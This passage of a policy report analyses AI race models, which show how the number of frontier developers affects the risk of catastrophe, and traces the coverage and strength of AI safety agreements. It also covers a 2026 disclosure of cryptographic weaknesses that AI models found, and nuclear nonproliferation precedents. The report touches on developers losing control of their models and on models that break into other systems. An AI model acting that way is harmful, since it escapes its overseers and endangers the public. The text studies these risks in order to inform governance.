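Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, perhaps because nobody knows which line of research will work. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the reduction hurts the team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost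 balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged but lowers the cost, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when µ and e are both 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
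| Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five. With more teams, the leader therefore has a smaller lead on average and less room for caution.

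Extra teams make the race safer only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, teams take risks if their capability is below 1.5 in a two-way race and below 3 in a five-way race. A disaster can happen only if the best team is below that threshold. The chance of that is 9% with two teams and 8% with five, and the overall risk of disaster is 3% with two and 1.3% with five.

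This exception is not very reassuring, because it applies only to races that are already fairly safe. At an enmity of 0.5, a race among five teams becomes safer than a race between two once µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is about 5%. When µ is 1, the risk is 56% for two teams and 72% for five.

Lower enmity can offset the added risk from more teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team values money given to the chosen causes 60% as much as money it keeps. Pledging five eighths of the prize then halves the effective enmity. If capabilities are public and µ is 1, the pledge lowers the risk for five teams from 83% to 67%, about the same as for two teams without a pledge. But the pledge takes effect only if every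 team signs, so each extra team could block it by refusing.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) studied a race between two developers and questioned the assumptions that the smallest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's precautions matter. They found that when luck also affects who wins, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, because developers that discover a large gap between them compete less. This result supports agreements that rely on inspection. But if the loser's system can also cause harm, the race becomes more dangerous, because each developer leaves some of the safety work to the other.

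### One careless team among many

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers that copy whichever strategies earn the most, instead of calculating their best strategy. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start out careful and stay careful only as long as their rivals do. Careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones, but each has a probability p of a setback that makes it lose everything it has earned.

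When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than any income along the way, the developers as a group do better if all are careful, provided that

p > 1 − 1/s.

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, this means a risk above 33%. The number of developers doesn't affect this threshold. But copying leads them to be careful only when

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where N is the number of teams in each race and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At the same speed advantage, the risk has to exceed 78% with two teams, 88% with three, 94% with five and 98% with ten. Between 33% and the higher threshold, everyone would be better off if all were careful, yet carelessness spreads. Extra teams widen this range, although most of the widening comes from the first few.

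Adding teams increases the danger because a careless team beats any number of careful ones. A careful team gets a share of the prize only if every other team is careful too, and a larger group is more likely to include a careless team, as in the unilateralist's curse. In a race, though, the other teams also learn from one team's carelessness that being careful won't win them the prize.

The result depends on the race being short. In a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, careful developers usually do well. Han and colleagues find cases where developers are more careful than is good for them as a group. These cases become more common as teams are added, because each careful team pays for its own precautions while the size of the market stays fixed. However, their measure of the group's good counts only the developers' earnings. A government that also cared about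 bystanders would want more caution than the level that maximizes those earnings.

### Why a third competitor might make the others more careful

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models AI as a danger like the one some physicists working on the atomic bomb feared in 1942, that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. If they were right, the first sufficiently powerful bomb would kill everyone, whoever built it, and if they were wrong, no number of such bombs would ignite the atmosphere.

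Each developer chooses a level x, which measures how few restrictions it places on its AI. Somewhere there is a threshold beyond which an AI causes a catastrophe, but nobody knows where it is. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the least restricted AI. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and developer i wins with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α).

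The exponent α measures how decisive a small advantage is. A catastrophe lowers every developer's payoff by 1, and the prize is worth π to the winner.

In any equilibrium, all the developers choose the same level. A developer with tighter restrictions than its rivals would face the same danger as they do but win less often, so it would do better to loosen them. The common level is stable only if no developer gains by loosening its restrictions slightly more. Doing so would raise its chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two developers, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. The increase is smaller with more rivals because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest, but the catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many rivals it has.

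The danger appears with the second developer, because a single developer would win the prize anyway and could stay at a safe level. If each developer values the prize no more than it fears the catastrophe, each addition after the second makes the safest equilibrium safer or leaves it unchanged. In an example from Polborn, π is 0.1, α is 30 and the danger rises in proportion to x. For this example, a formula in the paper gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

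The formula makes the decline too steep because it checks only that no developer would gain from a very small change. With five developers at the 32% level, one that loosened its restrictions by 6% would raise its chance of the prize from 20% to 59% while adding about two percentage points of danger. The developer would gain from doing this, so the 32% level isn't stable. Allowing for larger changes raises the figures to about 38% with five developers and 34% with ten, so extra competitors still help, but much less than the formula implies.

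The model's conclusion is also less reassuring because the most eager developer determines how dangerous the safest equilibrium is, and Polborn keeps that developer's eagerness the same as the group grows. If three developers joined the original two, and one of the newcomers valued the prize at 0.2, the chance of catastrophe would be about 54%, higher than with the original two.

Everyone removing all restrictions is also always an equilibrium, since one developer's caution is pointless if another is completely reckless. Polborn expects developers to settle on the best equilibrium available. But in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's laboratory games, large groups were much worse than pairs at reaching the cooperative outcome, even though it was stable.

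### Dividing a fixed amount of money and talent

Polborn later reached a different conclusion with two co-authors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. Safety reduces the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more companies share them, the companies together put more into speed and less into safety.

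When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an article by the researchers' university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. Below the critical number, they can also reduce the danger, because each company has enough for both speed and safety, but above it they increase the danger.

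This model assumes a fixed pool of resources, so it fits splitting OpenAI in two better than it fits Moonshot's arrival. Moonshot brought its own investors and engineers, and OpenAI did not have to spend less on safety as a result. The assumption is more realistic for AI chips, which are in short supply, so one developer's purchase can leave fewer for another.

The effect of an extra competitor depends partly on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project could make this race safer in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

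### How much faster racing makes the leaders go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantitatively models the race during a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower delays the rewards but gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each stage. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all the labs.

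A lab will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a *hurdle*. For labs that follow a common rule, it is just the monthly discount rate r, because arriving later delays everyone's rewards equally. For each of N racing labs, it is

N × r + κ(N − 1)π.

The first term contains N because each lab's research accounts for only 1/N of the total hazard, so a lab that speeds up endangers its own future less than it endangers the whole industry's. The second term represents each lab's incentive to win the prize from the other N − 1 labs. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

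| Labs | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three labs is an assumption, not a prediction. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then uses the model to calculate how the outcome changes from that starting point. If the chance of catastrophe with three racing labs is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. Racing then adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69, which is still by far the larger part of the total.

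These figures also assume that a fourth lab leaves the total hazard at a given pace unchanged, so the same hazard is divided among more labs. Gan also considers a version in which each lab's hazard is fixed, so every new lab adds to the total. The hurdle then rises from 7.5% with two labs to 8.3% with three, but falls to 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, because each lab has a smaller chance of the prize while a catastrophe would still destroy the rest of its business. Labs may therefore slow down a little as their number grows beyond three. But in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs, the total risk still rises with each addition because there are more places where something can go wrong.

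An agreement is more valuable when there are more labs, but it is also harder to keep. When total hazard is fixed, a common rule prevents 47 percentage points of risk with two labs and 75 with four. But each lab would also have more to gain from being the only one to break the rule, because it could take the prize from more rivals.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it, so none can slow down in response to a rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the firms are level, both pause if their AI is only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, and both race if it is far ahead. Self-interested firms can therefore sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty, which Gan's model doesn't allow for. Gan, summarizing their work, adds that hidden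 capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain.

### What happens if every finding is public

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so speed would not help anyone win the prize. Each lab would also weigh time against danger exactly as the whole industry would. Suppose one of three labs increases its research. When findings are private, that lab gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but causes only a third of the total hazard. When all three share their findings, the same research makes them all arrive earlier by a smaller amount and raises the hazard in the same proportion.

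Openness lowers the risk here by more than making the prize independent of speed would on its own. If a lottery chose the winner but findings stayed private, three labs would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. With complete and immediate publication, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%, the same as under the common rule.

Real releases fall well short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes. With Gan's value for κ, a three-month lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 25%, and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. Labs can also keep some research to themselves, which gives each lab its own reason to speed up. Foreign rivals can use whatever the labs publish, which Gan leaves out.

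Publishing weights is also different from publishing findings, because a finished model doesn't reveal everything its developer learned by building it. Gan considers only the danger that developers lose control of their own AI, not the danger that other people download an open model and use it to cause harm. Gan's result is therefore a good argument for sharing research among leading labs, but a much weaker one for releasing powerful models to the public.

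Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could lead the labs to devote more compute to safety. But if all three raised safety's share of their compute from 5% to 25%, the rest would still go to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

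A promise by one lab to slow down wouldn't achieve much either. If one of the three adopted the pace of the common rule, the other two would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such promises because they expect rivals to slow down in response to a believable commitment. Rivals slow down in both models, but the models differ on whether they slow down enough to matter.

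### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

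The player who had gone further won a 100-point prize, but could then lose everything through a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. It reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, if the winner had chosen unsafe development in every round.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that a player whose opponent had just chosen unsafe development had more than twice the odds of choosing it too.

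The experiment is better evidence that carelessness spreads between players than that falling behind causes it. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for the player's first move. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, a larger lead was estimated to raise the odds of choosing it again.

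Every race had two players, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding competitors. If developers copy any careless rival they can see, having more competitors gives them more rivals to copy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, whose choices were more extreme than people's.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

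| Model | Main assumption | Effect of another competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner's precautions count | More danger, except in some races where teams know only their own capability |
| Han and colleagues, short race | One careless team beats all the careful ones | Carelessness spreads even when it is very risky |
| Polborn | The least restricted AI determines the danger for everyone | Less danger after the second developer, if the newcomer is no more eager than the others |
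| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies divide a fixed pool of resources | More danger |
| Gan, total hazard fixed | Each lab causes a smaller share of the hazard | Each lab races harder, and danger rises |
| Gan, hazard per lab fixed | Each lab adds its own hazard | Each lab may slow down, but total danger rises |
| Gan, all findings public | No lab can get ahead | No change in pace |

The models differ mainly in how much a developer suffers from its own carelessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team suffers from its carelessness only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. In the version of Gan's model with a fixed total, each lab's share of the hazard also shrinks as the number of labs grows. In Polborn's model, a developer suffers the full harm from its carelessness however many rivals it has. Polborn's assumption seems more realistic if any advanced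 AI model could cause a catastrophe, since Moonshot's existence doesn't make OpenAI's models safer.

It also matters whether developers share one danger or each add their own. If the danger lies in a technique that they all use, ten developers working at the same level may be hardly more dangerous than two. But each company can separately have a theft or an accident, or misconfigure its safeguards, so those risks add up. AI development involves both kinds of danger, so the total risk probably rises with the number of developers, even if each becomes slightly more careful.

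The danger also depends on how much a small lead is assumed to be worth. If a month's head start counted for half as much, Gan's three labs would have a 49% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a larger improvement than removing one of the three. Fast followers might make a lead less valuable while also adding to the competition. By Gan's formula, if a lead counted for half as much, five labs would face a hurdle of 6.9%, below the 8.3% for three labs in the original contest, so they would race less hard. Whether fast followers reduce the value of a lead by half is an empirical question that can't be settled with these models.

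The models generally treat a newcomer as the equal of existing competitors, although most of the recent newcomers trail the leaders. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where capabilities are public, a team that enters in third place or lower has no effect on the risk, because only the gap between the top two matters. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager similarly find that, in their model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can produce any desired level of safety, because a developer with a big lead can be careful without being overtaken. A newcomer adds the most pressure on the leaders when it is close enough to threaten their lead.

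## What has happened to AI safety agreements as the field of developers grew?

The race models leave out agreements, but developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, some of them with governments. The table compares six of these arrangements and shows how many of the ten developers within a year of the frontier in early December 2026 had signed each one. xAI's signature is counted as SpaceXAI's, and Zhipu's as Z.ai's.

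| Agreement | Date | Signatories | Near-frontier developers covered | Holdouts among the ten | Content | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July and September 2023 | 7 companies, then 15 | 5 of 10 | SpaceXAI and the four Chinese developers | Testing before release, protection of weights, sharing of information on risks | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023, with an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 | 4 companies, later 6 | 5 of 10 | SpaceXAI and the four Chinese developers | Sharing of information and safety practices | None announced |
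| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | 7 of 10 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Published risk thresholds, and a promise to stop if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | None |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | 26 companies by August 2025, plus xAI for the safety chapter | 5 of 10 | Meta and the four Chinese developers | Risk assessment, security, incident reports, copyright | Fines under the AI Act |
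| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | 6 companies | 5 of 10 | Amazon and the four Chinese developers | Four layers of controls and audits | None |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies on the first day | 2 of 10 | Google, Meta, Amazon, SpaceXAI and the four Chinese developers | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | None |

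### Who signed

Anthropic and OpenAI joined all six arrangements, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot joined none. But in December 2024, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 Chinese companies that signed similar commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association.

The Seoul commitments had the best coverage. TVC News notes that the signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the leading American ones. In September 2024, all five developers within a year of the frontier had signed. By December 2026 there were ten such developers, and three of them, all newcomers, had not signed. Coverage fell without any signatory having to withdraw. The three newcomers all publish the weights of large models, so they are the developers whose promise to withhold a dangerous model would matter most.

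The number of signatories is a poor measure of an agreement's coverage. The Paris Call has more than twice as many as the Accord, but they include Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Google and Meta stayed out. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States and China did too, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion. Hugging Face, a less prominent signatory, may matter more than it seems to because it can take down open models.

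Even the official lists of the Paris Call's endorsers differ. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists six states and ten companies, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states, but lists only nine companies because it does not include the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

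### Did wider membership bring weaker terms?

The company agreements with the most members don't have the weakest terms, as we would expect if larger groups could agree only on less.

In September 2023, eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined the seven that had made commitments to the White House in July. Many of their promises resembled the earlier ones, according to *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Membership more than doubled without obviously weakening the commitments. But most of the new companies weren't training frontier models, so the promises required little of them. It would have been much harder to keep the commitments intact while doubling the number of leading developers.

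The Seoul commitments went further than those of 2023 and had more signatories. As written, they contain the most demanding promise in the table. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

The Accord has only six signatories and contains no such promise. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the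 terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The Accord is firmer than the Seoul commitments about who audits the companies, but weaker about what happens if a company fails an audit. Gan points out that the companies do not have to publish the audit results. This limits how much the audits can help cooperation, because a company that cannot see its rivals' results has no more reason to trust those rivals than before. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns.

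The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) fits the expected pattern better, because its text is heavily qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the parties will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. However, the commitment to build in ways to shut a model down applies to training and internal use as well as public release, which is more than many rules cover. The wording also became slightly stronger as states joined. The first version called for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the version with nine states added verification.

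Government declarations are better evidence that wider membership weakens terms. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk. In February 2025, 58 countries signed a statement in Paris calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". Over the same period, the number of near-frontier developers doubled.

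But most of the additional governments at the summits had no frontier developer to restrain, so attendance doesn't measure the number of developers. The host, President Macron, also chose to move the 2025 meeting away from safety and towards adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Seoul signatories had expected that meeting to settle which risks were unacceptable.

Six agreements are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship between membership and strength. Rankings of the six by membership and by strength would need a correlation of about 0.89, close to a perfect match, to make chance an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. There is also no agreed way to rank their strength, because a promise to stop and a promise to hire an auditor are different kinds of commitment. The six cases are not independent, since many of the same companies signed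 several of them and later texts borrowed from earlier ones. The record is enough to reject the idea that a larger membership always means weaker terms, but not to show whether the growth of the field has made agreements somewhat weaker than they would otherwise have been.

### Politics, rivalry and enforcement

Politics explains the absence of some important parties better than the number of developers does. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the 2025 Paris statement, although China did. At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation presented "the rejection of global governance" as a policy, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A government that objects to global rules in principle would presumably object whether the world had three developers or ten. The British case suggests that positions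 can change, because the United Kingdom was on the Dutch government's list for the Paris Call 21 months after the Paris statement.

**Rivalry between leaders** could explain the agreements' weak terms on its own. None of the six agreements limits the speed of development. This was already true in 2024, when no Chinese developer was within a year of the frontier, so the later growth of the field cannot have caused the omission. In Gan's model, even two labs race much faster than they would under a common rule, and the Accord does nothing to slow them. The growth of the field could still help explain why there is still no limit. Interest in one has risen since 2024, but more companies would now have to accept it.

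The leading companies do cooperate when doing so barely hurts their competitive position, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models. According to Mascellino, the Accord's language about models that break into other systems followed embarrassing disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so those three already shared a problem.

**Lack of enforcement** affects large and small agreements alike. The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR had found frameworks from 12 of the 20. Mistral and all three Chinese signatories were among the other eight, none of which faced any penalty. A larger group may attract more companies that sign without following through, because each can take credit for signing and leave the work to others.

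The EU code shows that an agreement can have both many members and real penalties. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The penalties come from the Act itself, which applies to any company selling a general-purpose model in Europe, including those that have not signed the code, like Meta.

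Some of the most concrete commitments were between a single developer and the government, so rivals did not have to agree with one another. Google, Microsoft and xAI each agreed to let CAISI, the American testing body, assess early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The government can add another company to such an arrangement without renegotiating with the others.

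### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The companies' own safety policies may be more vulnerable to the spread of AI capabilities than their joint declarations are. These policies set out which safeguards a company will apply when its models reach a dangerous level of capability, and some let the company do less if its rivals do less.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind similarly states in its framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them.

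Anthropic's policy used to contain such a clause too. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The more demanding measures still depend on other companies.

One developer can activate several of these clauses at once. Suppose three leaders have each promised strong safeguards for models that could help with a biological attack, and each promise lapses if anyone releases an equivalent model without comparable safeguards. If two followers reach that level within six months, and each has an independent 20% chance of making such a release, there is a 36% chance that all three promises lapse. With five followers, the chance is 67%. The leaders' promises therefore become less reliable as the field grows, even though the leaders are no less careful.

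A shorter lag also brings forward the earliest date at which a leader could relax its safeguards, because a follower must reach the dangerous level before it can release a model that triggers the clause.

How much harm relaxing safeguards does depends on the danger. Once anyone can download an unguarded model that can help design a weapon, a filter on an equally capable closed model protects people much less, because an attacker will use the unguarded one. But if OpenAI loses control of one of its own models, another company's weak safeguards don't make the accident any less harmful. A clause that covers both misuse and accidents therefore lets a company cite a rival's weak safeguards to justify accident risks that the rival did nothing to create.

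A company that fears losing its customers to a less careful rival may refuse to make an unconditional promise, and a conditional one is better than nothing. Conditional behaviour also sustains cooperation in the repeated games described earlier, but there the condition is that the other members cooperate. The clauses in company policies can be triggered by a developer that never promised anything and may not care whether the leaders respond. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer also gives little reassurance when that developer has almost no safeguards.

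### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and users have to move to different methods because a software patch can't fix them. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected.

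The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

American agencies described the danger differently. On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions could be accurate if few people can exploit the weaknesses now but more will be able to later.

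This restraint involved two companies in the same country, with one government to coordinate them. Publishing an attack would have brought them prestige but probably few customers, so they had little temptation to defect. Anthropic does publish such work when it appears harmless. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

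The joint statement binds nobody else. Google, the third leader, did not sign it, and the two companies themselves pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Their restraint therefore buys time only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses. If the closest follower in this skill is L months behind and e months have passed since the discovery, the time left is

L − e.

A larger field can shorten this time, because L belongs to whichever follower is closest, not to the average one.

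The discovery dates are secret, so this example assumes that the first discovery came on 1 October 2026 and that organisations began replacing their vulnerable systems on 5 December, at a steady pace over two years. The table shows how much of this work they would have finished when the first follower arrived.

| Lag in this skill | Follower finds the weakness | Time left on 5 December | Share of systems replaced by then |
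|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Start of January 2027 | 4 weeks | 4% |
| 6.5 months | Mid-April 2027 | 4.4 months | 18% |
| 7 months | Start of May 2027 | 4.8 months | 20% |
| 10 months | Start of August 2027 | 7.9 months | 33% |

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. With an October discovery, a lag of nine months or more would guarantee that they finish in time. Most other organisations are likely to be slower. Replacement also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, and a later attacker could still read them.

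The first row uses the general lag of the best open-weight model, which Raschka calculated in response to the cryptography news. It is a poor estimate here because it compares followers with public models, while the discoveries came from unreleased ones. About 105 days passed between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of a public model of similar ability. Adding that to Raschka's 93 days gives the 6.5 months in the second row. The third row is the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills, and the fourth is the longest lag that AISI found in its earlier cyber tests. None of these figures measures the ability to find new mathematics in a cipher.

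Breaking a cipher takes only one success, so a follower whose model has a lower average score on benchmarks could still do it by trying many times, as long as it can recognise a success. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a full attack like the one on a weaker version of HAWK is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Suppose a leader's model has a 10% chance of finding such an attack on each attempt, and a follower's has a 1% chance. The leader would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and the follower 230. Claude's work on HAWK took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. A follower with enough chips could run hundreds of attempts of that length at the same time.

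Leaders have an advantage with subtler results. According to the same blog post, a modest speed-up, like the one against AES, is hard to check by running the attack. A formal proof can help, but human experts often have to check that it proves the right statement. A follower without those experts might produce a correct attack without knowing that it is correct.

The announcement may also shorten the lag. Researchers elsewhere now know that there are weaknesses to find, that they are mathematical, and that the post-quantum standards don't share them, which narrows the search considerably. The companies limited what outsiders can learn by withholding the methods and dates, but they could hardly ask the world to change its cryptography without disclosing that weaknesses exist.

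Two companies found such weaknesses within the same few months, which suggests that a third may soon find some too, although the companies did not disclose whether they had found the same ones. Some of the others who could find these weaknesses do not appear on any AI benchmark. A government agency or a mathematician could have discovered one years ago and kept quiet, in which case the companies' restraint would not delay them.

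## Could the spread of capabilities make cooperation easier?

The spread of AI capabilities might help cooperation by giving rivals a common enemy. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography endanger Chinese users as well as American ones, so a criminal group that learned to exploit them would be a problem for both governments. The spread of capabilities might also make a lead less valuable, make rivals less anxious about each other's gains, and give more countries a reason to demand rules.

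### A common enemy

Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that terrorist groups could use AI against both the United States and China as AI capabilities spread. Brookings' *ai risks from non state actors* says small groups and even individuals may now have abilities once limited to large states and sophisticated armed forces. They could run hundreds or thousands of AI agents at once to look for weaknesses in a bank or a power company. Epoch AI's October test showed that an open model can already produce working software exploits.

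The usual precedent for cooperation against such a threat is nuclear nonproliferation. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to restrain the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were adversaries. But the threat alone did not bring them together. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reports that in 1963 the Kennedy administration tried to interest the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in stopping China from getting the bomb, but he did not take up the idea.

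The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Blasts from the Past* (2004) that China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, led American leaders to take the spread of nuclear weapons much more seriously. In January 1965, a committee led by the former defence official Roswell Gilpatric advised President Johnson to make stopping the spread a priority, partly because it expected American influence to decline as more countries got the bomb.

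The Soviet Union worried more about West Germany than about China. It would not accept a treaty that let NATO give West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons, and the talks advanced only after the United States gave up its plan for a joint NATO nuclear force. The two governments still disagreed about whom they feared most, but they presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

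A second newcomer, India, prompted another agreement. In May 1974, it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States then brought together the main exporters of nuclear technology, as Burr recounts in *A Scheme of "Control"* (2014). Seven countries began meeting in London in 1975, including the Soviet Union and France, though France had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They agreed on common conditions for exports, so that no supplier could win a contract by asking for fewer safeguards. France and West Germany resisted a ban on selling plants that extract plutonium, so the group only promised restraint in such sales.

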